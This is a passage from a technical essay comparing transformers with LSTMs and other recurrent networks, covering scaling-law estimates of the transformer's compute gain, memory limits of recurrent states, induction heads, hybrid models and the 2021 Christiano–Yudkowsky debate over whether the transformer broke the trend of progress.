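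Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) compared transformers and LSTMs more directly in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained both on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The transformers had up to 1.5 billion weights. With the same number of weights, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but they predicted less accurately than the transformers further in, where there was more earlier text to draw on.

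This comparison with LSTMs matches the number of weights instead of the compute. The two are closely related because both designs use each weight about once per token in the forward pass. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that comparing positions adds only a small share of the total arithmetic for most of their transformers. But models of equal size use equal compute only if they train on the same number of tokens, and the comparison does not control for this. It is therefore better evidence of where in a passage the transformer's advantage appears than of how many operations the transformer saves. An advantage that appears only late in a passage suggests that transformers learn more per operation largely because they make better use of context.

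The first sign that the transformer's curve is steeper came from speech. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), Droppo and Elibol compared LSTMs and transformers as acoustic models, which process recorded speech. For each compute budget, they took the lowest loss each design reached. Above a floor common to both designs, this loss fell with an exponent of −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for transformers. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but the transformer's steeper curve meant it would eventually overtake the LSTM.

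With those exponents, the power of C in the gain formula is 1 − 0.167/0.197, or 0.15. The gain then grows by a factor of 1.4 for every tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.9 in the text experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. The two studies used different data, so neither can be used to confirm the other's numbers, but in both the gain grows with compute.

### Estimates from published results

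Published results offer another way to estimate the transformer's effect. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected the scores of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts. Of these models, 103 were transformers and most of the rest were recurrent networks. The paper fitted one scaling law to all of them, with an extra factor by which the transformer architecture could lower the loss.

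The estimated factor is 4.6 percent. Loss falls so slowly with compute in their fit that the older designs would need a median estimate of 7.2 times as much compute to make up the difference, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Ho and colleagues calculate that this gain is about a fifth of all the progress in training methods over nine years, measured on a logarithmic scale.

This method gives transformers and other models the same exponents, so the estimated gain can barely grow with scale. It is 6.6 for a budget of 10²² operations and 7.2 for a budget a thousand times larger. Ho and colleagues also tried scaling laws with other assumptions about the exponents, including some in which the exponents changed over time. These predicted the results of held-out models about as well, so the data cannot rule out a gain that depends on scale. They also note that they did not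 control for context length, and that tests with more than 1,000 tokens might favour transformers more.

Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues estimated a 60-fold gain from the switch to transformers, which is much higher than the actual estimate. They contrast it with the far smaller gain in their own small models. The 60 is probably a mix-up, because just before giving their own estimate, Ho and colleagues mention a 61-fold gain as an example from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown.

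That example concerns English-to-French translation. Hernandez and Brown compared the base transformer with Seq2Seq, an LSTM system from 2014 whose training took an estimated 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations. The transformer's whole training run took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, and it reached Seq2Seq's score about 20 percent of the way through:

4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

Those two systems are three years apart, and translation improved in other ways during that time. The same method gives a ninefold gain over GNMT, Google's recurrent system from only a year before the transformer. Both calculations also take the transformer's training compute from Vaswani and colleagues, who estimated it from chip time.

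With the corrected number, the studies roughly agree on small models but disagree on large ones. In small models, Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of about 8, close to the 7.2 of Ho and colleagues. At the compute used for recent large models, Ho and colleagues' estimate is still about 7, while Gundlach and colleagues' is in the hundreds. The scaling law of Ho and colleagues assumes a nearly constant gain, and their data included few large recurrent networks that could have contradicted it.

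Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, put the transformer's gain at between 20 and 50. One of the paper's authors, Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the range as "10-50x at large scale". These figures have a weak basis. Sanderson and colleagues did not train any LSTMs for them, but divided training costs in the 2017 translation results:

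7.7 × 10¹⁹ / 3.3 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 23

1.2 × 10²¹ / 2.3 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 52

In both cases the larger compute figure is for an ensemble of ConvS2S models, and comparing against several convolutional networks at once inflates the gain. The compute figures again reflect chip time.

The more useful part of the paper is its distinction between methods that help at every scale and "compute-dependent" methods, which help mainly in large runs. Sanderson and colleagues classify the transformer as compute-dependent, citing the speech results. They attribute this to its parallelism, which can explain a reduction in chip time but not in operations.

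### Training both designs side by side

Gundlach and colleagues tested this question directly by training LSTMs and transformers on C4, a large collection of web text, with the same tokenizer and sequences of 128 tokens. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. They trained every model on 40 tokens per weight and counted the operations with a software profiler, so idle chips could not distort the result.

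The researchers trained two versions of the transformer. The modern one includes refinements made after 2017, such as a better way of encoding positions. The "retro" one reverses four of these refinements to resemble the original design. A poor choice of learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights, can ruin a comparison, so the researchers tried eight rates at each of eleven sizes for each type of model. They then fitted a formula to set the rate for the main experiments.

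According to the latest revision of the paper, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. (The curves in the table above give slightly lower values because the published exponents are rounded.) The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067. The steeper curve therefore came with the original transformer, and the later refinements added little. At a loss of 5.3, the four refinements that the researchers reversed had together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33.

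Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute budgets of leading models to estimate the transformer's historical contribution. They estimated that switching from LSTMs improved compute efficiency by a factor of 77 at 2017 budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets. These figures are for an early transformer whose developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice to use most additional compute for larger models and relatively little for more data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that model size and data should grow equally, which Gundlach and colleagues count as a separate improvement.

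By 2023, all the improvements the researchers examined had produced a combined 3,360-fold gain, including a 352-fold gain from the switch to transformers. Because separate gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. By this measure, the switch accounts for 72 percent of the progress (log 352 divided by log 3,360).

The published curves roughly reproduce the factors of 77 and 352 only if the compute budget is the transformer's. The factors therefore estimate how much more compute an LSTM would have needed to match a transformer of the time. The paper's trend line puts the 2023 budget at roughly 10²² operations, so the LSTM would have needed about 4 × 10²⁴. That is more than ten times what OpenAI used for GPT-3, and the LSTM would have run at lower throughput.

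Other accounts of this work give different numbers. A commentary in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI cites the gains in the paper's first version, which were 6.3 and 26 at the two losses and more than 20,000 at about 10²³ operations. The last figure covers all the improvements combined by 2025, and the first version attributed a factor of 846 to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from Forethought, gives 28 at about 10¹⁷ operations and 91 at 2017 budgets. The measured gains changed by no more than about a quarter between the first version and the latest, while the total for 2023 fell by half, from 6,930 to 3,360.

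### How far the curves can be trusted

The models were so small that training even the largest LSTM, with 20.5 million weights and 40 training tokens per weight, took only about 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. On the published curve, an LSTM trained with that much compute has a loss of 4.8 and would need about eight times as much to reach 4.4. The gain of 29 therefore seems to rely on extending the LSTM's curve slightly beyond the experiments, and the gain for 2023 relies on extending it by a factor of more than 10 million in compute.

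The small size of the models is the main weakness, according to Epoch AI's commentary, because the finding that gains depend on scale might not hold in larger experiments. After speaking with Hans Gundlach, the paper's first author, the commentary's author attributed the small models to a shortage of computing power. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the extrapolation depends on the slopes by making the difference between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller. If the loss at 10¹⁶ operations stays as measured, the total gain by 2023 ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the coefficients stay fixed instead, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. They prefer the first test because the second also changes the predicted losses in the range they measured. In both tests, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction together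 account for most of the progress. The direction of the result is much more certain than the factor of 352.

Another concern is that the LSTMs had only one layer, while the largest transformers had about sixteen. Gundlach and colleagues also trained two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size. Earlier work had also found that one layer was best for LSTMs of about 10 million weights. These results resolve the concern for small models, but they don't show that one layer would still be best for an LSTM with billions of weights.

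The single layer also makes the LSTM's curve harder to extrapolate. The largest LSTM turned its hidden state into probabilities using a table with 384 weights for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The table had 19.3 million weights, leaving only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. Nearly all the operations therefore went into the table, whereas more than half of the largest transformer's weights were in its layers. The table's weights grow in proportion to the length of the hidden state, but the recurrent layer's weights grow with the square of that length. Most of the compute in a very large LSTM would therefore go into the recurrence, and there is no particular reason for loss to fall at the same rate as before.

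The training settings may have favoured the transformer in one way and the LSTM in another. The LSTM's backward pass covered only 32 tokens at a time, so it received no direct training signal about links between tokens further apart than that, while the transformer could learn from all 128. But 128 tokens is a short passage, and Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind on later tokens, so longer passages would probably have widened the gap.

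The objection Gundlach and colleagues take most seriously is that their LSTM may not have been tuned well enough. They improved it considerably by turning off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training to prevent it from memorising the data. In one test, this lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Other settings might bring further improvements. Researchers long thought that stochastic gradient descent, a simple training algorithm, was much worse for transformers than the more elaborate Adam, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

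In their defence, Gundlach and colleagues note that their transformer's exponent agrees with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 in an independent study. They found very little published work on how LSTMs scale, so the LSTM's exponent has no comparable check. The field spent years learning to scale transformers well, and they acknowledge that similar effort might improve the LSTM's curve. That curve also doesn't describe all recurrent networks, since *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM reaches a lower loss than transformers for the same compute.

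### The choice of reference model

When a gain grows with scale, measured progress depends on which model is the baseline. Suppose a laboratory trains the same type of transformer every year and changes only the budget, which grows 4.2-fold a year, as the budgets of leading models have. Its methods show no improvement over an earlier transformer of the same type, but they seem to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, because the larger budget brings a larger gain. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues calculated this apparent progress at about 63 percent a year.

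The saving is real even though the laboratory discovered nothing new in those years, because an LSTM would need ever more compute to match the transformer. But the example shows that new ideas do not account for the whole saving. Forethought illustrates this with the first version's figures. Between 2017 and 2025, better methods brought a 21,400-fold gain at the budgets that leading laboratories had. If budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the same methods would have brought only a 155-fold gain.

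The second position therefore partly depends on the first. If the transformer's gain grows with compute, only laboratories that can carry out very large runs can get most of it, and parallel training helped make such runs practical.

The dependence on scale also affects whether the transformer counts as an efficiency or a capability innovation. The paper's trend line puts leading compute budgets in 2017 at about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. With a gain of 77, an LSTM would have needed about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations to match a transformer trained on that budget. Google had enough compute for this, as it had already used an estimated 1.1 × 10²¹ operations to train its recurrent ensemble for French, so the transformer's learning advantage in 2017 was one of efficiency.

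Training the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 78,000 times as many operations to match it, or almost ten million times the compute of GPT-3. No laboratory could realistically provide that, so at this scale the same advantage would count as a new capability. But this calculation extends the LSTM's curve more than thirteen powers of ten beyond the largest LSTM in the experiments.

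## The case that attention gave models a new ability

According to the third position, the weakness of LSTMs on the later tokens of a passage is more than a difference in efficiency. A transformer can look up any earlier token when that token becomes relevant, whereas a recurrent network must compress the text into a fixed-size state before seeing what comes next. Longer training can improve this compression, but the state stays the same size.

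### How a transformer looks up a phone number

Suppose a prompt lists names and phone numbers, including "Powell 6093", and ends with "Powell". For simplicity, each name and each number is one token. A transformer has to find the earlier "Powell" and output the token after it. Matching the two occurrences of "Powell" locates the name but not the number, so matching alone is not enough.

Two attention heads in different layers can solve this together. At every position, the head in the lower layer attends to the previous token and copies information about it. The vector for "6093" then contains the information that "Powell" came before it. In the higher layer, the query from the final "Powell" matches the keys of positions that immediately follow a "Powell". Softmax gives "6093" most of the attention weight, and the value vector at that position makes "6093" the most probable next token.

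Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call the head in the higher layer an induction head. They identify such heads by giving a model the same random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's probability. The match depends only on the prompt, so the head can complete a pair of tokens that never occurred together in the training text.

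If the question comes after the list, an LSTM reading "Powell 6093" has no information about which entry it will need, so it has to store them all. If the question comes first, it can remember one name and ignore everything else until that name appears. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, tested both orders with transformers, LSTMs and Mamba, a linear recurrent network. They trained the models on sequences of up to 30 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The recurrent models still answered perfectly when the question came first, but did poorly when it came last. With the question last, the transformers lost relatively little accuracy up to 100 tokens.

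### What a fixed-size state can hold

A counting argument gives a strict limit. Suppose a recurrent network reads a random string and then has to reproduce it. Once it has read the last token, everything it retains about the string is in its state. A state of s bits can take 2ˢ different values, and each value leads to one output if the network always picks the most probable token. With D possible tokens, there are Dᴸ strings of length L. The network can reproduce at most one string for each value of the state, so

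share of strings copied correctly ≤ 2ˢ / Dᴸ

A recurrent model needs a state of at least L · log₂ D − 1 bits to copy at least half of all strings of length L over an alphabet of D symbols. Adding weights without enlarging the state does not change this limit.

The limit applies to any memory, but a transformer's store of keys and values grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings by finding the last n tokens earlier in the text and outputting whatever followed them. This method can fail only if the string contains the same n tokens twice. For a random string of L tokens, each drawn from D possible tokens, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ, which is less than 0.8 percent for 300 letters and n = 5. Their trained transformer seems to have learned something similar. When they planted repeated sequences in the test strings,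 its accuracy began to fall only when the repeats reached five tokens.

A recurrent network needs as much memory to look up a single token as it does for the extreme task of copying a whole text. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, proved this by imagining two people. One runs the network on a text and sends only its final state to the other, who uses the network to retrieve the token at some position. The second person could recover the whole text by starting again from that state for each position, so the state must contain about as much information as the text. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, does not help, because the network would write those steps from the same state.

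The same limit affects some problems that do not look like retrieval. One is deciding from a list of connections whether a graph is a tree, meaning that exactly one path links any two nodes. Wen and colleagues proved that a recurrent network whose memory grows more slowly than the graph must eventually fail at this, even with chain of thought. A transformer of constant size can solve it with chain of thought, provided that the precision of its numbers grows slowly with the length of the text. They also proved that adding one transformer layer at the end of a recurrent network removes this limit. With that layer and chain of thought, the network can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

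These theorems don't establish how long a text has to be before the limit matters. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Modern states are much larger. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights based on Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. Each of its 56 layers has a state of 8,192 × 128 numbers, for a total of 59 million. At 16 bits per number, that is enough to encode 52 million tokens from its vocabulary of 256,000. Yet the model did much worse than a transformer at looking up entries in a phone book of about 1,000 tokens. Its state was more than large enough for the list, so the difficulty must have been in storing the entries in a form from which the model could retrieve them.

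The transformer in that comparison uses its memory far less efficiently. For each token, each of its 32 layers stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each, making 262,144 numbers in total. After 224 tokens, it stores as many numbers as the whole Mamba-2 state. Although 18 bits would be enough to identify each token, the transformer's method keeps every entry separate and easy to find.

A recurrent state has to mix its entries. Many linear recurrent networks use a matrix as their state and store each pair of a key k and a value v by adding their product to it:

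Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜᵀ

Reading the matrix with a query q returns a sum over all the stored pairs:

Hₜᵀ q = (k₁·q) v₁ + (k₂·q) v₂ + … + (kₜ·q) vₜ

If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, a query equal to k₂ returns exactly v₂, because all the other products are zero. But in a space with K dimensions, at most K keys can be at right angles to one another. With more than K pairs, some keys overlap and the result is a blend of several values. Softmax attention also returns a weighted sum, but its exponential function can give nearly all the weight to the best match.

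A larger state therefore helps, and so do better rules for updating it. DeltaNet, for example, removes the old value for a key before writing a new one. Such designs have narrowed the gap in retrieval, but Mishra and colleagues still found a significant gap in 2026. An LSTM's state is harder to enlarge, because it is a vector and each recurrent matrix needs a row and a column for every number in it. An ordinary LSTM layer would need 1.1 trillion weights in each recurrent matrix to match the state size of one of those Mamba-2 layers.

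### Copying and recall in trained models

Jelassi and colleagues also measured how easily each design learns to copy. They trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million weights on random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. LSTMs learned to copy shorter strings but not strings of 300 letters. Their failure is weaker evidence, because the largest LSTM the researchers managed to train had only 40 million weights.

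In another test, the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 tokens and then had to copy longer ones. The LSTM's and Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. The transformers' accuracy depended heavily on how they represented positions. A transformer using an encoding that the researchers designed for copying remained almost perfectly accurate up to 1,000 tokens.

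Language models rarely have to copy random letters, so it matters how often ordinary text requires a lookup. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) investigated this using 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, all trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text. They compared transformers with gated convolutions, which combine positions using filters that are the same for every text. They included RWKV among the gated convolutions, although most researchers regard it as a recurrent network.

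The researchers separated the tokens that a model could predict by recalling an earlier phrase. If a text has already mentioned Tim Rice, for instance, "Rice" is easy to predict after the next "Tim". They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair that had already occurred in the same text but occurred no more than 1,250 times in training. The table gives their results for models with about 360 million weights. Perplexity is another way to express the loss, and a perplexity of 4 means the model gave the right token a probability of one in four on average.

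| Model | Perplexity, all tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

RWKV did worse than the transformer only on recall tokens and was slightly better on the rest. Recall tokens made up 6.4 percent of the text but accounted for, on average, 82 percent of the gap between the gated convolutions and the transformer. Making a model larger did little to close the gap on recall tokens. A transformer with 70 million weights had a perplexity of 2.41 on them, while a Hyena model twenty times its size had a worse perplexity of 3.43.

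To test whether a simple gated convolution did worse than a transformer because it lacked lookup, Arora and colleagues added attention to three of its layers. Full attention lowered its perplexity from 11.01 to 8.59, below the transformer's 9.44. Using attention only at tokens that had already occurred in the text, where a lookup might help, lowered it to 9.54, but using attention at random tokens raised it to 12.94. This is good evidence that the benefit came from recall and not merely from the extra layers.

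The study did not include LSTMs, so the 82 percent figure does not apply to them. Fixed filters are also a weaker form of memory than Mamba's state, whose updates depend on the input. The newer comparison by Mishra and colleagues suggests that LSTM-like networks do even worse, since the recurrent networks with vector states in that comparison scored about 20 points below Mamba-2 on realistic retrieval tasks.

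### Learning from examples in the prompt

Recall is the simplest form of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, and suggested that these heads also work with approximate matches. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the head would match a new English word to the earlier English words and favour the kind of token that followed them.

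Olsson and colleagues studied the training of 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, most of this improvement appeared during a short period early in training, and induction heads formed at the same time. When they changed the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later, the improvement also came earlier or later. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the improvement. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues describe their case as circumstantial.

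If induction heads were the only way to learn in context, recurrent networks could not do it. An experiment from the same year seemed to confirm this. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) showed models sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. In training, each type of character always had the same label, so a model could memorise the labels. In the test, the characters were new and had the arbitrary labels 0 and 1, so the model had to use the examples.

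The transformer learned to do this only if the training data contained many types of character and the same ones recurred within a sequence, as words do in a text. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs with the same depth and number of weights never did better than chance, despite an extensive search for good training settings.

A year later, *Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) reported a different result from the same type of experiment. It compared thirteen architectures and found that all three recurrent networks, including the LSTM, could learn the character task from examples. But they succeeded in only a few training runs and failed on average, so Lee and colleagues attribute the successes to a lucky choice of settings. On easy versions of three other tasks, such as recalling pairs and fitting a line to data, every architecture learned in context,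 but transformers, Mamba and some other modern designs were much more reliable than the LSTM.

Recurrent networks can therefore learn in context, at least for short prompts and small models. More recent work suggests that they also arrive at solutions similar to those of transformers. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, a 2025 paper, describes how transformers retrieve information from a prompt in two stages. One head gathers each relevant segment, such as an answer option, into a single token, and a later head selects among these summaries. State-space models such as Mamba learn the same strategy, but with smoother, less sharply separated patterns.

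For some forms of in-context learning, a model needs only a running summary. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines this mathematically with a generalised form of linear regression. State-space models can reach the optimum when the task is to update an estimate as examples arrive. Attention therefore has an advantage only on tasks that need details from the earlier text, and recurrence is stronger on some other tasks.

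### Abilities at equal loss

Compute-equivalent gain, the measure behind the second position, treats two models with the same loss as equally good. But loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them depend on recall. In Arora and colleagues' 360-million-weight models, the transformer's loss on recall tokens was 0.69 and RWKV's was 1.34. Because those tokens were only 6.4 percent of the text, the difference of 0.65 added just 0.04 to RWKV's average loss. A model that was very slightly better on the other tokens could therefore match the transformer's average loss while being much worse at recall.

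Jelassi and colleagues compared published Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Mamba had slightly lower perplexity at each size, so a comparison of loss would have ranked it as the better design. The researchers then gave each model a phone book and asked for one number from it. When the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia, with 410 million weights, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion.

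The largest models also differed on more ordinary material. They answered questions on short paragraphs with similar accuracy, but Mamba's accuracy fell faster as the paragraphs got longer. Both designs copied text less accurately when the researchers shuffled its words, and the largest Mamba failed every time with 300 tokens. Shuffled text is harder to compress, so this result would be expected if the fixed state was the bottleneck.

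Equal loss does not guarantee equal abilities among models without attention either. When Lee and colleagues trained small models on children's stories, an LSTM and a convolutional network reached similar losses but differed considerably in how much they gained from extra context.

Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia made the comparison at a larger scale, training a transformer and a Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion weights, on the same data. They matched size and data instead of loss, so their comparison differs slightly, but it shows how the gap changes with further training. The table gives accuracy in percent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, given here with five worked examples before each question.

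| Training tokens | Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 trillion | Average of five common tests | 67.9 | 68.6 |
| 1.1 trillion | MMLU | 46.3 | 29.2 |
| 3.5 trillion | Average of five common tests | 68.1 | 70.6 |
| 3.5 trillion | MMLU | 50.1 | 48.7 |

After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 matched the transformer on the common tests, but on MMLU it scored barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. MMLU requires the model to pick the right answer from four options and reply with its letter, so it tests retrieval from the prompt as well as knowledge. With about three times as much training, the gap nearly disappeared. If a model can reach the same result with more data, the difference is one of efficiency, even if it looks like a missing ability at first.

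On the phone-book test, by contrast, Mamba-2 still had trouble after 3.5 trillion tokens, and Waleffe and colleagues concluded that this weakness persisted no matter how long the models trained. This result is therefore better evidence for the third position than the much larger early gap on MMLU.

A small amount of attention was enough to remove the weakness. The Nvidia researchers also trained a hybrid model with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 feed-forward layers and only four attention layers. After 3.5 trillion tokens, it beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. A version adapted to longer texts looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. On 23 tests with long texts, the hybrids matched or slightly exceeded the transformer on average, although they had difficulty with three that required answers from several documents.

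### What attention does in hybrid models

Hybrids also let researchers separate the two kinds of memory within one model. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied two recent families of hybrids, Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1. They let a model read a context, deleted either the keys and values or the recurrent state, and then asked a question. The models kept 64 to 98 percent of their normal accuracy at looking up items when they had only the keys and values, but got none right when they had only the recurrent state.

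The recurrent state had a different role. When the context included an instruction to answer only in French, a model with only its keys and values could name the requested language but replied in English. With only the recurrent state, it usually replied in French. That state also seemed to preserve the general meaning of a text without its exact words. After a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", a model with only the recurrent state often wrongly reported that it had contained "sleep".

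Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in a condition that never occurs in training, which could itself cause errors. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the keys and values from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 percent of cases, the answer contained the fact from the first context, in the language requested in the second.

Recurrent models without attention have some recall, even though the recurrent state failed completely at lookup in the experiment. Training puts little pressure on a hybrid's recurrent layers to learn recall, because its attention layers can do it. The roles of the two kinds of layer are also less separate than the experiment suggests. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that a hybrid's recurrent layers help construct the query that its attention layers use for the lookup.

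### Attention before the transformer

The evidence for a distinct ability is therefore fairly strong, but the ability belongs to attention, which is older than the transformer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, whose work Irie and Gershman cite among the precursors of self-attention, added attention to a recurrent translation network in 2014. Earlier networks had to compress the whole source sentence into one vector before translating it. With attention, the network could look back at every source word as it produced each word of the translation. Another precursor, by Cheng and colleagues in 2016, let an LSTM attend to its own earlier states, so it could also retrieve information from the text it was processing.

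The theorem of Wen and colleagues and the success of hybrids indicate that a recurrent network with some attention can do much of what a transformer can. Such a network can look up earlier text without being a transformer, so the transformer added parallel training rather than the new ability.

The 2017 translation results also limit how much the new ability can explain. Google's GNMT was an LSTM system with attention over the source sentence, so it could already look up any source word. The transformer still translated better with no more chip time, so its advantage must have come largely from something other than access to the source text.

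## Whether the transformer broke the trend of progress

Attention had been in use for three years when the transformer appeared, and several research groups were trying to do without recurrence. In 2016 Uszkoreit and others at Google had published a small model that compared pairs of sentences using attention and no recurrent layers. ByteNet and ConvS2S had replaced recurrence with convolutions. The fourth position, which is based on this history, is that the transformer was one sizeable step in a steady series of improvements, and that something similar would soon have appeared without Vaswani and colleagues. The opposing view is that recurrent networks had nearly reached their limit, and progress would have stalled unless researchers abandoned them.

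### The 2021 argument

In 2021 the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated in writing how suddenly very powerful AI might arrive, and used the transformer as one of their test cases. Christiano expects large gains from single ideas to become rarer as a field grows, because more people are already looking for them. Yudkowsky thinks gains as large as the transformer's could well continue.

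Christiano at first dismissed the switch from LSTMs to transformers as a counterexample to his view because he thought the effect was too small. His test was whether a clever idea helps more than spending four times as much on compute. He then looked up the 2017 translation results and estimated an efficiency gain of about 100-fold from the German figures and 10-fold from the French ones. This surprised him, and he counted it as evidence against his view. He may have conceded too much, since the same figures can support anything from no gain to a 300-fold one.

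Christiano also argued that the transformer built on earlier designs. He described it as more or less an LSTM with attention, with the LSTM taken out. Deep networks also owed a lot to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so give the training signal a short path through many layers. Christiano sees progress as an accumulation of such parts, which different people developed in different places.

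Yudkowsky guessed that the best earlier designs would have failed or levelled off if scaled up to the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's first transformer language model, from 2018. He did not insist, however, that the transformer was a big insight. Christiano replied that almost any method works badly far beyond the scale it was developed for. He thought a fair comparison would be with a recurrent network that researchers had kept adjusting as it grew.

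Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who follows research on scaling, objected to Christiano's dismissal in a comment on the published conversation. He wrote that LSTMs with more than 100 million weights hardly existed because they scaled poorly, citing Kaplan and colleagues and the speech experiments of Droppo and Elibol. He argued that without the transformer, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3 and found that it failed, and the field might then have kept to small recurrent networks for years. He thought this was clear from the record, because no recurrent network had rivaled the large transformers.

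Christiano answered that the record cannot show what researchers would have done in a world without transformers. He also asked which invention that world was supposed to lack. If only the 2017 paper is missing, many people are still one step away from self-attention, because LSTMs with attention were popular before 2017. A world in which attention itself never caught on would look more like Branwen's, but Christiano found that world implausible. The absence of large LSTMs after 2017 is weak evidence that they would have failed, because once transformers worked, no laboratory had much reason to spend millions testing them.

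Branwen's own estimate from the speech results is less dramatic than his conclusion. He extended both scaling curves from the largest speech experiments to the compute of GPT-3, a factor of 36,400. If the two designs start level, the published exponents give

36,400^(0.197/0.167 − 1) ≈ 6.6

so an LSTM would need six or seven times the transformer's compute. That is above Christiano's yardstick of four, but it's hardly a wall. Branwen regarded the figure as a lower bound, because the speech models were already so close to the lowest possible loss that there was little room left for a difference. The text experiments of Gundlach and colleagues later supported him on this point, with gains in the hundreds, although only by extending their curves a long way.

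In 2025 Branwen sketched a tutorial, *you could have invented transformers*, which gives a history fairly similar to Christiano's. It starts with n-grams, which predict a word by counting short sequences of words, and reaches the transformer through a series of models, each with lower perplexity than the last. A design can be a short step from its predecessors and still make far better use of compute.

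### How large recurrent models had become

The recurrent models of 2016 to 2018 allow a partial check of Branwen's claim. In 2016 Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google trained a very large LSTM on the Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of news sentences, and another team there built GNMT. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues combined LSTM layers with a mixture of experts, a large set of feed-forward networks, only a few of which process each token. In 2018 the Allen Institute for AI released ELMo, a pair of LSTM language models that supplied word representations to other systems. The same year Raul Puri and colleagues at Nvidia trained a multiplicative LSTM, or mLSTM, on 40 gigabytes of Amazon product reviews. In an mLSTM, the current input changes how the network transforms its previous state.

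| Model | Weights | GPUs | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jozefowicz's LSTM, 2016 | 1.04 billion | 32 K40 | about 3 weeks |
| GNMT (English to French), 2016 | 278 million | 96 K80 | 6 days |
| Mixture-of-experts LSTM, 2017 | 4.4 billion, plus word tables | 32 K40 | 2 days |
| ELMo, 2018 | 94 million | 3 GTX 1080 | about 2 weeks |
| Nvidia's mLSTM, 2018 | 86 million | 128 V100 | 4 hours |
| GPT-1 (transformer), 2018 | 117 million | 8 P600 | 1 month |

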